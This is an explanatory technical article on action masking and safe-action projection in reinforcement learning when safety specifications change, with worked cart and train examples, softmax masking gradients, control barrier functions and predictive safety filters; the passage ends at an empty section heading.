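# Action masking and safe-action projection in reinforcement learning when the safety specification changes

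## Background: safe states, safe actions and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors, such as crashing a drone into a wall, can do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn. Engineers therefore often add a layer between the agent and its environment that lets only safe actions through. Action masking and safe-action projection are two designs for this layer. Action masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Safe-action projection lets the agent propose any action and, if the proposal is unsafe, executes the nearest safe action instead.

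Both designs start from a safety specification, a statement of what must never happen, such as "never pass this line". Most of the theory assumes that the specification stays the same, but in operation it often changes. For example, a dispatcher may take back a stretch of track, or a robot's sensors may detect an obstacle missing from its map. Explaining how such a change affects the layer and the agent behind it requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning and control theory.

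### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple of five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

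The return is the sum of the rewards from some time t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours early success. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π.

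Policy-gradient methods write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and improve it by small steps. Each step moves θ in the direction in which the expected return J rises most steeply, a procedure that *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes as plain gradient ascent. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states it as

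∇J(θ) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s) · Q_π(s, a),

where μ(s, a) measures how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, again with later visits discounted. In effect the update raises the probability of actions with high returns at the expense of the others.

Nothing in this setup prevents the agent from taking a harmful action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent has to explore to learn what its actions do, and may pick a dangerous one while it is still uncertain. Penalties in the reward can make such choices rarer but do not rule them out, even after training. A filter is a layer that rules them out by checking each action before the system executes it. A filter computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment is called a shield.

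Filters were in use before they were applied to reinforcement learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student fighter pilot who lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system detected the dive, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This kind of filter needs no information about the controller it overrides, which may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network. That is much of its appeal for learned policies, whose inner workings are hard to verify.

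### Three sets that share a name

Authors use the phrase "safe set", or something very close to it, for three different things.

The allowed set, G, contains the states that the specification permits at a given moment. For a car in front of a wall, G contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show why being in G is not enough to keep the car safe. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the specification, but no driver can prevent the crash.

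The invariant set, Inv(G), contains the states from which the agent can choose actions that keep the system in G forever, whatever the disturbances. It therefore excludes such doomed states. A disturbance is anything outside the agent's control that affects how the system moves, such as wind, a slippery rail or another driver. In the car example, Inv(G) consists of the states in which the car still has room to brake.

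The safe action set belongs to one particular state. It contains the actions after which the system is certain to be in Inv(G) again. If f(s, a, w) is the state that follows s under action a and disturbance w, then

Safe(s) = { a : f(s, a, w) ∈ Inv(G) for every w }.

The definition uses Inv(G) rather than G because an action can lead to a state that is still in G but from which the system can no longer be kept in G. Such a state is outside Inv(G) and has no safe action. Every state in Inv(G) has at least one safe action, and a safe action always leads to a state that also has one.

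Terminology varies between papers. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls G the safe set but warns that not every state in it is safe under actuator limits. Krasowski and colleagues also call G the set of safe states. Hobbs and colleagues call G the constraint set or allowable set, reserve "safe set" for an invariant subset of it, and call the largest such subset the viability kernel. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses nearly the same terms but calls the largest invariant subset the "maximal safe set". Könighofer and colleagues use "winning region", a term from game theory. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) calls the safe action set the "set of safe controls". The distinction between G and its invariant subsets matters because a filter that checks only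 whether the next state lies in G will let the car speed toward the wall and intervene too late to prevent a collision.

### Computing the invariant set

Inv(G) comes out of a simple procedure. Start with S = G. Go through the states in S and delete each one that has no action certain to lead to a state in S. A deletion can ruin other states that relied on the deleted one, so go through S again, and stop when a full pass deletes nothing. In symbols, S₀ = G and

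S_{k+1} = { s ∈ S_k : some action a has f(s, a, w) ∈ S_k for every w }.

The set that remains at the end is invariant, since each of its states has an action that is certain to lead to a state in the set. It is also the largest invariant set in G. Each state of any invariant set inside G has an action that stays within that set, so the first pass deletes none of its states, and neither does any later pass. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes the intermediate set S_k as the states from which the agent can keep the system inside G for at least k steps. The final set is a greatest fixed point, which *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) reaches by shrinking a set in the same way for systems in which nobody chooses actions.

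The following example applies the passes to a cart on a track of cells numbered from 0. The cart's speed ranges from 0 to 3 cells per turn. Each turn, the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the cart then moves forward at the new speed. The track is slippery, so a moving cart may slide one cell further. The specification permits cells 0 to 4 at any speed, which gives 20 permitted states.

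At speed 3, the most cautious action is to brake to speed 2, which carries the cart two or three cells. From cells 2, 3 and 4, this may take the cart beyond cell 4, so the first pass deletes those three states. At speed 2, braking carries the cart one or two cells, so the pass also deletes the states at cells 3 and 4. At speed 1 the cart can stop in its current cell, and at speed 0 it can stay there, so the pass deletes no states at those speeds.

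The second pass removes two states that the first pass kept. From cell 0 at speed 3, braking leads to cell 2 at speed 2, or to cell 3 at speed 2 if the cart slides. Cell 2 at speed 2 is still in S, but cell 3 at speed 2 is not, and the agent cannot control whether the cart slides. The pass therefore removes cell 0 at speed 3. It also removes cell 1 at speed 3. A third pass removes nothing, so thirteen states remain.

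| Speed | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | deleted in pass 2 | deleted in pass 2 | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 1 |
| 2 | kept | kept | kept | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 1 |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

On a dry rail 16 states would be safe, so the possible slide makes three of them unsafe. The safe action sets follow from the table. For instance, in cell 0 at speed 1, braking and holding the speed are safe, but accelerating is not, because it may put the cart in cell 3 at speed 2.

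Könighofer and colleagues do the same computation by growing the set of dangerous states instead of shrinking the set of safe ones. They give its running time as linear in the size of the graph of states and transitions, but that graph grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables make 10,000 states and five make ten billion. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) therefore describes the computation as exponential in the number of state variables.

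*Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) notes that when positions and speeds are continuous, the passes may never end, and the intermediate sets are not invariant. Stopping early therefore leaves a set that is too large and still contains doomed states. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) avoid this by dividing the continuous space into finitely many cells and overestimating where each action may lead. The passes then end, though the resulting set may be smaller than the true Inv(G), which reduces performance but not safety. Krasowski and colleagues similarly define their safety check so that it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

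### A train that must stop before a line

For some systems a formula does the work of all the passes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a point e, the end of the stretch of track that the network's scheduler has assigned to it. The state consists of the position x and the speed v, and the allowed set G contains the states with x ≤ e. Suppose that the brakes can take off B metres per second in each second. The train then needs v/B seconds to stop and travels at an average of v/2 meanwhile, so it covers v²/2B metres. A state is therefore in Inv(G) if

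x + v²/2B ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the point where the train stops if it brakes fully from now on. Full braking does not shift that point, so a train inside Inv(G) can always stay inside by braking fully. Hobbs and colleagues arrive at the same condition for a car and a wall, with B = 1.

Suppose the train is at x = 0, moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a maximum braking of 1 m/s². Its controller chooses an action once per second. Feng and colleagues give the controller two actions, accelerating and braking. This example adds coasting, which the car of Hobbs and colleagues can also do. Accelerating, coasting and braking give the train an acceleration of +1, 0 and −1 m/s², respectively, for the coming second. The track an action needs is the distance the train covers in that second plus the braking distance from its speed at the end of that second.

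| Action | Distance in the next second | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Track needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (+1) | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 m | 21 m/s | 21²/2 = 220.5 m | 241 m |
| Coast (0) | 20 m | 20 m/s | 20²/2 = 200 m | 220 m |
| Brake (−1) | 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 m | 19 m/s | 19²/2 = 180.5 m | 200 m |

With the line at e = 250, the train can stop in time after any of the three actions, so the safe action set is {accelerate, coast, brake}. If the train accelerates, one second later it is at 20.5 metres with a speed of 21 m/s. Its stopping point, measured from the start, is now 284 metres if it accelerates again, 262 if it coasts and 241 if it brakes, so only braking is safe. If the train coasts in the first second instead, it is at 20 metres with its speed unchanged. The stopping points are then 261, 240 and 220 metres, so it can safely coast or brake.

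Suppose the train has coasted for that second and its policy now favours acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by what they do in such a case. Masking removes acceleration from the available actions, and the policy chooses between coasting and braking. Projection takes the proposed action, +1, and executes the closest safe action, 0 (coasting). Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not be close to the proposed one, such as full braking from a fallback controller.

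The calculations above use e = 250, but the scheduler assigns e and may change it while the train is moving. Corsi and colleagues point out that designers normally compute a shield for one specification, so a change during operation requires computing a new one, and the delay could be fatal. In the train example, recomputing takes negligible time, but the train is still moving at 20 m/s when the new specification takes effect, and its policy was trained under the old one.

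## Action masking

A policy that chooses from a list of actions is usually a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b),

where l_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions. Masking changes the scores before this step. The filter replaces the logit of every forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸. The softmax then gives those actions a probability of practically zero and divides the rest among the permitted ones. The agent samples its action from the new probabilities, and the learning algorithm uses the same probabilities when it updates the policy.

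After coasting for one second, the train is at 20 metres, moving at 20 m/s, with the line at 250 metres, and accelerating is unsafe. Suppose the network's logits are 2 for accelerating, 1 for coasting and 0 for braking.

| Action | Logit | Probability | Masked logit | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 0.67 | −10⁸ | 0.00 |
| Coast | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Brake | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.27 |

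Coasting remains about 2.7 times as likely as braking, because masking rescales the probabilities of the permitted actions without changing their ratios. The network is unchanged and still gives acceleration the highest score.

Masking keeps the forbidden entries instead of deleting them because a policy network has a fixed number of outputs, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) add in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that graphics processors are fast because they apply one operation to all states and actions at once, which a list of varying length would prevent.

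The procedure works only if at least one action is permitted. If every logit is set to −10⁸, the softmax gives all actions equal probability, and the agent picks a forbidden one at random. Every state in Inv(G) has a safe action, so this never happens with a correct mask and a fixed specification. But changing the specification can leave the system in a state where no action is safe.

### The gradient of a masked policy

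*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how masking affects learning with an example of one decision and four actions, a₀ to a₃. Every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy's parameters are the four logits, all equal to 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25.

Suppose the agent samples a₀. The update is the gradient of log π(a₀) multiplied by the return, which is 1. For a softmax, this gradient is 1 − π(a₀) for the sampled action and −π(a) for every other action a, which gives

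(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

The update raises the logit of a₀ and lowers the other three. Now suppose that a₂ is forbidden. The masked probabilities are 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the same formula gives

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The logit of a₂ now receives no update. Each vector is an estimate from a single sample. In both cases, the updates average to zero over all the actions the agent could have sampled, as they should when every action gives the same reward.

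Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still a policy gradient, even though something outside the network has altered the probabilities. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax, so the masked policy π′ is differentiable in the parameters θ. The policy gradient theorem requires only this differentiability, so it applies to π′. The argument relies on the mask depending only on the state. If the mask also depended on θ, a small change in θ could switch an action on or off, and the probabilities would jump.

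The frequently cited proof establishes the direction in which the return of π′ rises, but not how fast the agent learns or how good its final policy is. It holds for any mask, including one that forbids braking and permits a collision. It applies only to π′, not to how the network would behave without the mask. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) add in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the proof does not explain why training without a mask tends to fail. They attribute the failure to updates that also suppress an action in unvisited states where it is valid.

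### Masking against penalties

The usual alternative to masking was to let the agent try invalid actions and subtract a penalty from its reward. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it to the base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. Each command had eight components, including the map cell of the unit that should act. Usually only two cells held a unit the agent could command, so a random choice of cell was valid with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map and 2/576 on a 24×24 map.

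They trained the agents for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy, and repeated every run with four random seeds. The mask covered only the choice of acting unit and attack target, so the agent could still get other parts of a command wrong. They tried penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1. The table gives the average return at the end of training, with the best of the four penalties for each map.

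| Map | Masking | Best penalty | Naive masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 59.61 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 38.50 | 17.37 |

Penalties worked on the smallest map (4×4) and hardly at all on the others. Even on the 4×4 map, an agent trained with the largest penalty learned to avoid invalid commands but earned nothing. With masking, the agent found its first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. It needed 9% of the training time to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 18% on the largest.

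"Naive" masking samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example with four actions, the naive update after a₀ is still (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), although a₂ was never available. Averaged over the three permitted actions, the update is about +0.08 for each of them and −0.25 for a₂, so training keeps lowering a logit that doesn't affect the agent's behavior in that state. In µRTS, naive masking achieved the highest return on the 4×4 map, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But successive policies differed far more than under the other methods, and on the largest map the agent took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40.

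The last column shows results for agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with the mask and tested without it. On the 24×24 map, the return fell from 40 to 17.37, and the agent selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game. They stress that the agent still behaved usefully, and it did far better than agents trained with penalties. For a safety filter, the drop shows how much of the good behaviour came from the mask rather than the policy.

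The experiment is six years old and covers one simple task with four runs per setting, but the method has since become routine. Stappert and colleagues note that the software library Stable Baselines3 now includes an implementation based on Huang and Ontañón's. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) uses masked PPO to assign jobs to machines in a simulated factory where machines break down at random. When a breakdown removes actions mid-run, an external mask keeps the agent from choosing them.

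### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning has no action probabilities to mask. The agent learns an estimate of the action value Q(s, a) and, apart from occasional exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Masking has to restrict both the choice of action and this target, which becomes

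r + γ max_{a′ ∈ Safe(s′)} Q(s′, a′).

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show that an agent can stay safe but earn less if the mask restricts only its choice of action and not the learning target. The agent comes to a fork. The lower path is safe and ends with a return of 2. The upper path later divides into an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe one worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe branch, and the agent earns 1. If the target also leaves out forbidden actions, the upper path has a value of 1, so the agent takes the lower path and earns 2. In larger versions of the example, the masked target needed between 25% and 90% fewer samples than Q-learning that had to learn the restriction from a penalty.

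For a finite table of values and a fixed mask, the standard convergence argument still applies to learning with this target. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, their maxima over the same permitted actions also differ by at most d, so replacing every entry with its expected target leaves the tables differing by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeating this update makes any starting table converge to the optimal values among policies that obey the mask. Q-learning uses samples instead of expected targets, and converges if it keeps trying every permitted action and reduces its step size at a suitable rate.

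Published proofs cover related cases. Kalweit and colleagues prove that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges to the best policy under the constraints, but they leave further analysis of their Q-learning rule to future work. *β-DQN* (2025) contains a convergence theorem for the tabular case, with a target that includes only actions the agent's data cover sufficiently. This mask excludes actions for lack of data rather than for danger, but it enters the target in the same way as a safety mask.

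*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) proves that a form of Q-learning with masked rewards converges with probability one, given finite states and actions, bounded rewards and suitable step sizes. The mask is a list of weights on the components of the reward, and the maximum still ranges over all actions. The theorem therefore does not cover action masking, although Zabounidis and colleagues cite it as an analysis of masking in value-based learning. The paper also tests the method in Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards. A negative weight on the reward for lying reduced lies to nearly zero and hardly affected the win rate. The agent could still lie whenever the other rewards outweighed the penalty, which an action mask would have made impossible.

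None of these guarantees extends to neural-network value functions, because an update for one state also changes the values of others. The resulting errors can reduce the agent's reward, but they do not make the agent unsafe as long as the mask also restricts its choice of action.

### Continuous actions

Accelerations and steering angles vary continuously, so unsafe values can't be removed one by one from a list. Continuous masking instead maps the policy's whole output range into the safe region. Krasowski and colleagues did this for box-shaped safe regions, with a separate interval for each control, and required the safe box to have the same centre as the box of all possible actions.

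The train example shows how restrictive that is. The train is again at 20 metres and moving at 20 m/s, but its controller can now choose any acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s². If it accelerates at a for one second and then brakes fully, it stops at 240 + 20.5a + a²/2 metres. To stop by the line at 250 metres, it must choose an acceleration between −1 and about 0.48. The largest safe interval centred on zero runs from −0.48 to 0.48, which excludes full braking. If only braking were safe, no such interval would exist.

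Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, remove the restriction to boxes. Their methods need a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and they must be able to compute its centre and its boundary. Their "ray mask" moves each proposed action a along a straight line towards the centre c of the safe region:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe / λ_all) · (a − c).

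Here λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe region and to the edge of the full action space. In the train's case c is −0.26. A proposal of +1 becomes 0.48, and a proposal of −1 stays the same. A proposal of 0 becomes −0.11, so the train brakes slightly even though coasting is safe. Projection would leave that proposal unchanged but turn every proposal above 0.48 into 0.48, whereas the ray mask keeps different proposals distinct. Stolz and colleagues show that, because the mapping does not depend on the policy's parameters, the gradient of the log-probability is the same as without the mask.

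The "generator mask" takes less computation but requires the set of allowed actions to be a zonotope. This is a set of points c + Lz, where L is a fixed matrix for the given state and each entry of z lies between −1 and 1. A hexagon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long is an example. The policy chooses z, and the filter computes the action from it. L must have the same number of columns in every state, because that number determines how many outputs the network has. Several values of z can lead to the same action, so the gradient needs a correction that involves L.

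The closest relative of the masked softmax is the "distributional mask", which sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe region and rescales it inside. The logarithm of the new density is

log π′(a|s) = log π(a|s) − log ∫_safe π(b|s) db.

Computing the gradient of the integral is intractable for zonotopes, so Stolz and colleagues treat the integral as a constant. They suggest this simplification may explain why the distributional mask converged slightly less well than the others. In the discrete case, dropping the corresponding term gives exactly the naive update from µRTS.

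Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four control tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Its average return was −71 without a filter, −60 when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, −20 with the ray mask and 19 with the generator mask. On two drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as masking. The fourth task was a simulated walking robot with a limit on its total power, which only about 8% of its action space satisfied. The returns were 1 without a filter, 235 with replacement, 1,444 with the generator mask and 1,942 with the ray mask, though the returns with both masks varied widely between runs. PPO took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a filter, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. It took about 170 times as long with the distributional mask, so Stolz and colleagues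 left that mask out of the comparison on this task.

Requiring the set of allowed actions to be convex limits action masking. A car approaching an obstacle may be able to pass it on the left or right but not drive straight on. The safe steering angles then form two separate intervals, and any convex set that contains both also contains angles that lead to a collision. The filter therefore has to select one side before the policy chooses an action.

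### Impossible actions and dangerous actions

In µRTS the mask removed commands that the game could not carry out, whereas a safety mask removes actions that the system can carry out but that would cause harm. Papers often use one word for both. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid if it is applicable and safe, and Stolz and colleagues count physically impossible, forbidden and merely unhelpful actions as "irrelevant". The softmax computation is the same for all of them, but mistakes in the mask have very different consequences depending on the kind of action.

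Wrongly permitting a dangerous action is worse than wrongly permitting an impossible one, because the system executes the dangerous action, while the impossible one only wastes a step. Suppose that wet rails reduce the train's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², but the mask is still calculated with 1. The mask permits coasting at the start, when the train is at 0 metres and moving at 20 m/s. The braking distance from 20 m/s is now 250 metres instead of 200, so after coasting for one second, the train passes the line by 20 metres even if it then brakes fully.

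The two kinds of mask also require different knowledge. The rules of a game determine exactly which commands are possible, whereas a safety mask depends on predictions about the physical world. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything the real system may do, including disturbances and whatever the designers do not know. A second safeguard can limit the harm if the mask wrongly allows a dangerous command. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) describes industrial robots and power grids that reject a forbidden command or hand control to a separate safe controller. If this safeguard works, a dangerous command is little worse for the agent than an impossible one.

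The difference also determines whether an agent may learn the mask by trial and error. Reboul and colleagues study agents that do not know the mask in advance. Each attempt reveals a score that determines whether the action was valid, and an invalid action ends the episode. If the scores depend on d unknown numbers, then in the worst case, over enough episodes, any algorithm loses at least the reward of (d − 1)/4 full episodes. That loss can be acceptable in building design, one of their examples, because each attempt is a simulation, but on a railway an invalid action could cause the accident the mask is meant to prevent.

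Masks can also forbid too much. Stappert and colleagues use masks to impose rules of thumb, for example by permitting only order quantities close to a heuristic's recommendation. In a task that limited how many times the agent could switch off machinery, the agent never learned to manage the electrical load without such a mask. They also found that overly strict masks led to worse policies. An overly strict rule of thumb reduces performance, but a safety mask that wrongly forbids the only safe action leaves the system with no way to avoid harm.

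Combining masks can also leave no permitted action. Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. One permits an action only if both masks do, and the other gives one mask priority and applies the second only in states where the first forbids nothing. If a timetable rule had priority over the safety mask, the safety mask would not apply whenever the rule forbade an action, so the safety mask must either have priority itself or be combined in the first way. But if the safety mask permits only braking and the timetable rule forbids it, requiring both leaves no action, and the safety mask then has to override the timetable rule.

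## Projection onto the safe action set

Given a proposed action p, a projection filter finds the closest safe action u by solving

minimise ½‖u − p‖² subject to u ∈ Safe(s),

where ‖u − p‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two actions. Squaring and halving the distance does not change which action is closest, but it simplifies the derivatives. A safe proposal is its own closest safe action, so the filter leaves it alone.

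Take the train at 0 metres, moving at 20 m/s, with a controller that can choose any acceleration u between −1 and +1 m/s² for the coming second. By the same calculation as for continuous masking, it can stop by the line if

220 + 20.5u + 0.5u² ≤ e.

With e = 250, every acceleration satisfies this condition. With e = 210, only accelerations between −1 and about −0.49 do. Projection then changes a proposed acceleration of +0.5 to about −0.49 and leaves one of −0.7 unchanged.

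### One linear constraint

The train has a single control, so the filter only has to cut off the proposal at −0.49. With several controls, finding the closest safe action is an optimisation problem, but a formula solves it if the safe action set has one flat boundary. Suppose that an action is safe if g·u ≤ b, where g is a vector and b a number. If p violates this condition, the closest safe action lies on the boundary g·u = b, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary. Hence u = p − λg for some positive λ. Inserting this into g·u = b gives λ, and taking the maximum with zero covers safe proposals as well:

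λ = max(0, (g·p − b) / (g·g)).

For example, if the condition is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the proposed action is (1, 0.6), then λ = 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the filter executes (0.7, 0.3).

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used this formula as a "safety layer" on top of a policy network. Their method needs no model of the whole system, only a prediction of certain measurements that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature in a data centre. They approximate the next value of a measurement c as

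c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·u,

where a small neural network computes g(s) from the state. Requiring c(s′) ≤ C then gives one linear constraint with b = C − c(s). The network learns from logged transitions, in their experiments 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

Errors in the linear approximation can make the resulting action unsafe. For the train, dropping the quadratic term leaves 220 + 20.5u ≤ 210, so the filter would choose u = −0.488. The train would then stop at 210.12 metres, 12 centimetres past the line.

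Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They trained the agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. Across ten random seeds per task, agents with the layer never violated a constraint, while agents that were instead penalised near the walls often did, whatever the width of the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

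These results do not prove safety, because the constraint applies only to the next measurement. It keeps the next state in G, but not necessarily in Inv(G). Dalal and colleagues compensated with a margin. The layer started to correct the ball 0.1 units from the edge of a box one unit wide, and the spaceship 0.05 units from the wall. A fixed margin would work poorly for a train, because it would have to cover the braking distance from top speed and would then keep slow trains just as far from the line.

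The formula also fails if the closest safe action lies on two boundaries. Suppose the constraints are u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ u₁, and the proposed action is (1, 1). It violates only the first constraint, but correcting that gives (0, 1), which violates the second. The closest safe action is the corner (0, 0). *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) gives a test for such cases. The filter corrects all violated constraints together and accepts the result if it satisfies every constraint and no λ is negative. Otherwise, the filter tries combinations of boundaries until one passes the test. With two controls, it never needs more than two boundaries at a time, so ten constraints produce at most 56 combinations.

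### Control barrier functions

For the train, the constraint came from the formula for the braking distance. Control barrier functions provide constraints for a wider class of systems, those whose rates of change depend linearly on the action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then permits only actions for which

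dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Closer to the boundary it has to fall more slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, which also prevented the system from approaching the boundary when that was harmless.

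The function h is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues show that the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant under any controller that satisfies the inequality and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, meaning the controller keeps the system in that set. Conversely, if the set is bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, a suitable α exists under mild conditions.

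Since dh/dt depends linearly on the action, the inequality is a linear constraint. The projection therefore minimises a quadratic function, the squared distance, under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist. With one barrier function and no limits on the controls, the formula for λ gives the solution directly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines such constraints with performance goals in the same program, and its main application is cars.

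For the train, h can be the distance between its stopping point and the line, h = e − x − v²/2. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u), so the inequality with α(h) = kh becomes

u ≤ kh/v − 1.

With e = 210, h is 10 metres. For k = 1, the filter permits accelerations up to −0.5, close to the −0.49 from the direct calculation. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h ≥ 0, so the program always has a solution inside Inv(G).

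For k = 2, however, the filter allows coasting, and after one second of coasting the train can no longer stop before 220 metres. The theorem assumes a controller that reacts continuously, but the train's controller holds each choice for a second. Designers must therefore match k to the time between decisions or use a condition that covers the whole interval.

The distance to the line, e − x, would not work as h because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the acceleration. For k = 1, a train at 20 m/s satisfies the inequality until it is 20 metres from the line. Any closer, and no acceleration satisfies it. As *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out, a purely geometric constraint may leave no action that prevents a later violation. The main difficulty for nonlinear systems is constructing a barrier function that takes limited controls into account.

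### Predictive safety filters

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter that does not require computing a large invariant set in advance. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of N actions that satisfies all constraints, ends in a terminal set, and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The terminal set is a region, often small, from which a known controller can keep the system safe. The filter executes only the first action, keeps the rest as a backup plan, and repeats the search from the next state.

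For the train, the terminal set can be all states in which it is stopped before the line. The train needs 20 seconds of full braking to stop from 20 m/s. With a horizon of 19 seconds, the filter finds no plan, although the train could stop in time. With 20 seconds, the only plan is to brake fully from the start, so the filter executes −1. With 21 seconds, it can begin with −0.5. A longer horizon makes the filter less restrictive, but the search takes more computation. If the terminal set were Inv(G) itself, a horizon of one second would be enough, and the filter would be an ordinary projection.

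If the search fails, the filter shortens the horizon to the remaining length of the last successful plan. The rest of that plan solves the shorter problem. Once the plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over. This procedure is safe if the model is exact. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints along the plan so that the system stays safe with a chosen probability.

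According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, an invariant terminal set guarantees that if the filter has a plan at one step, it will have one at the next, because it can extend the old plan with an action that keeps the system in the terminal set. The search for a plan is a quadratic program for linear systems with flat-sided constraints and terminal sets, but for nonlinear systems it is a non-convex problem, which is harder to solve reliably in the time available.

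Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation of one fixed backup policy. The train's condition is an example, with full braking as the backup after one second at acceleration u. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* points out that such methods often judge a proposed action by whether the backup manoeuvre would still succeed. The filter may therefore intervene even when the policy would have remained safe on its own.

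### Action aliasing

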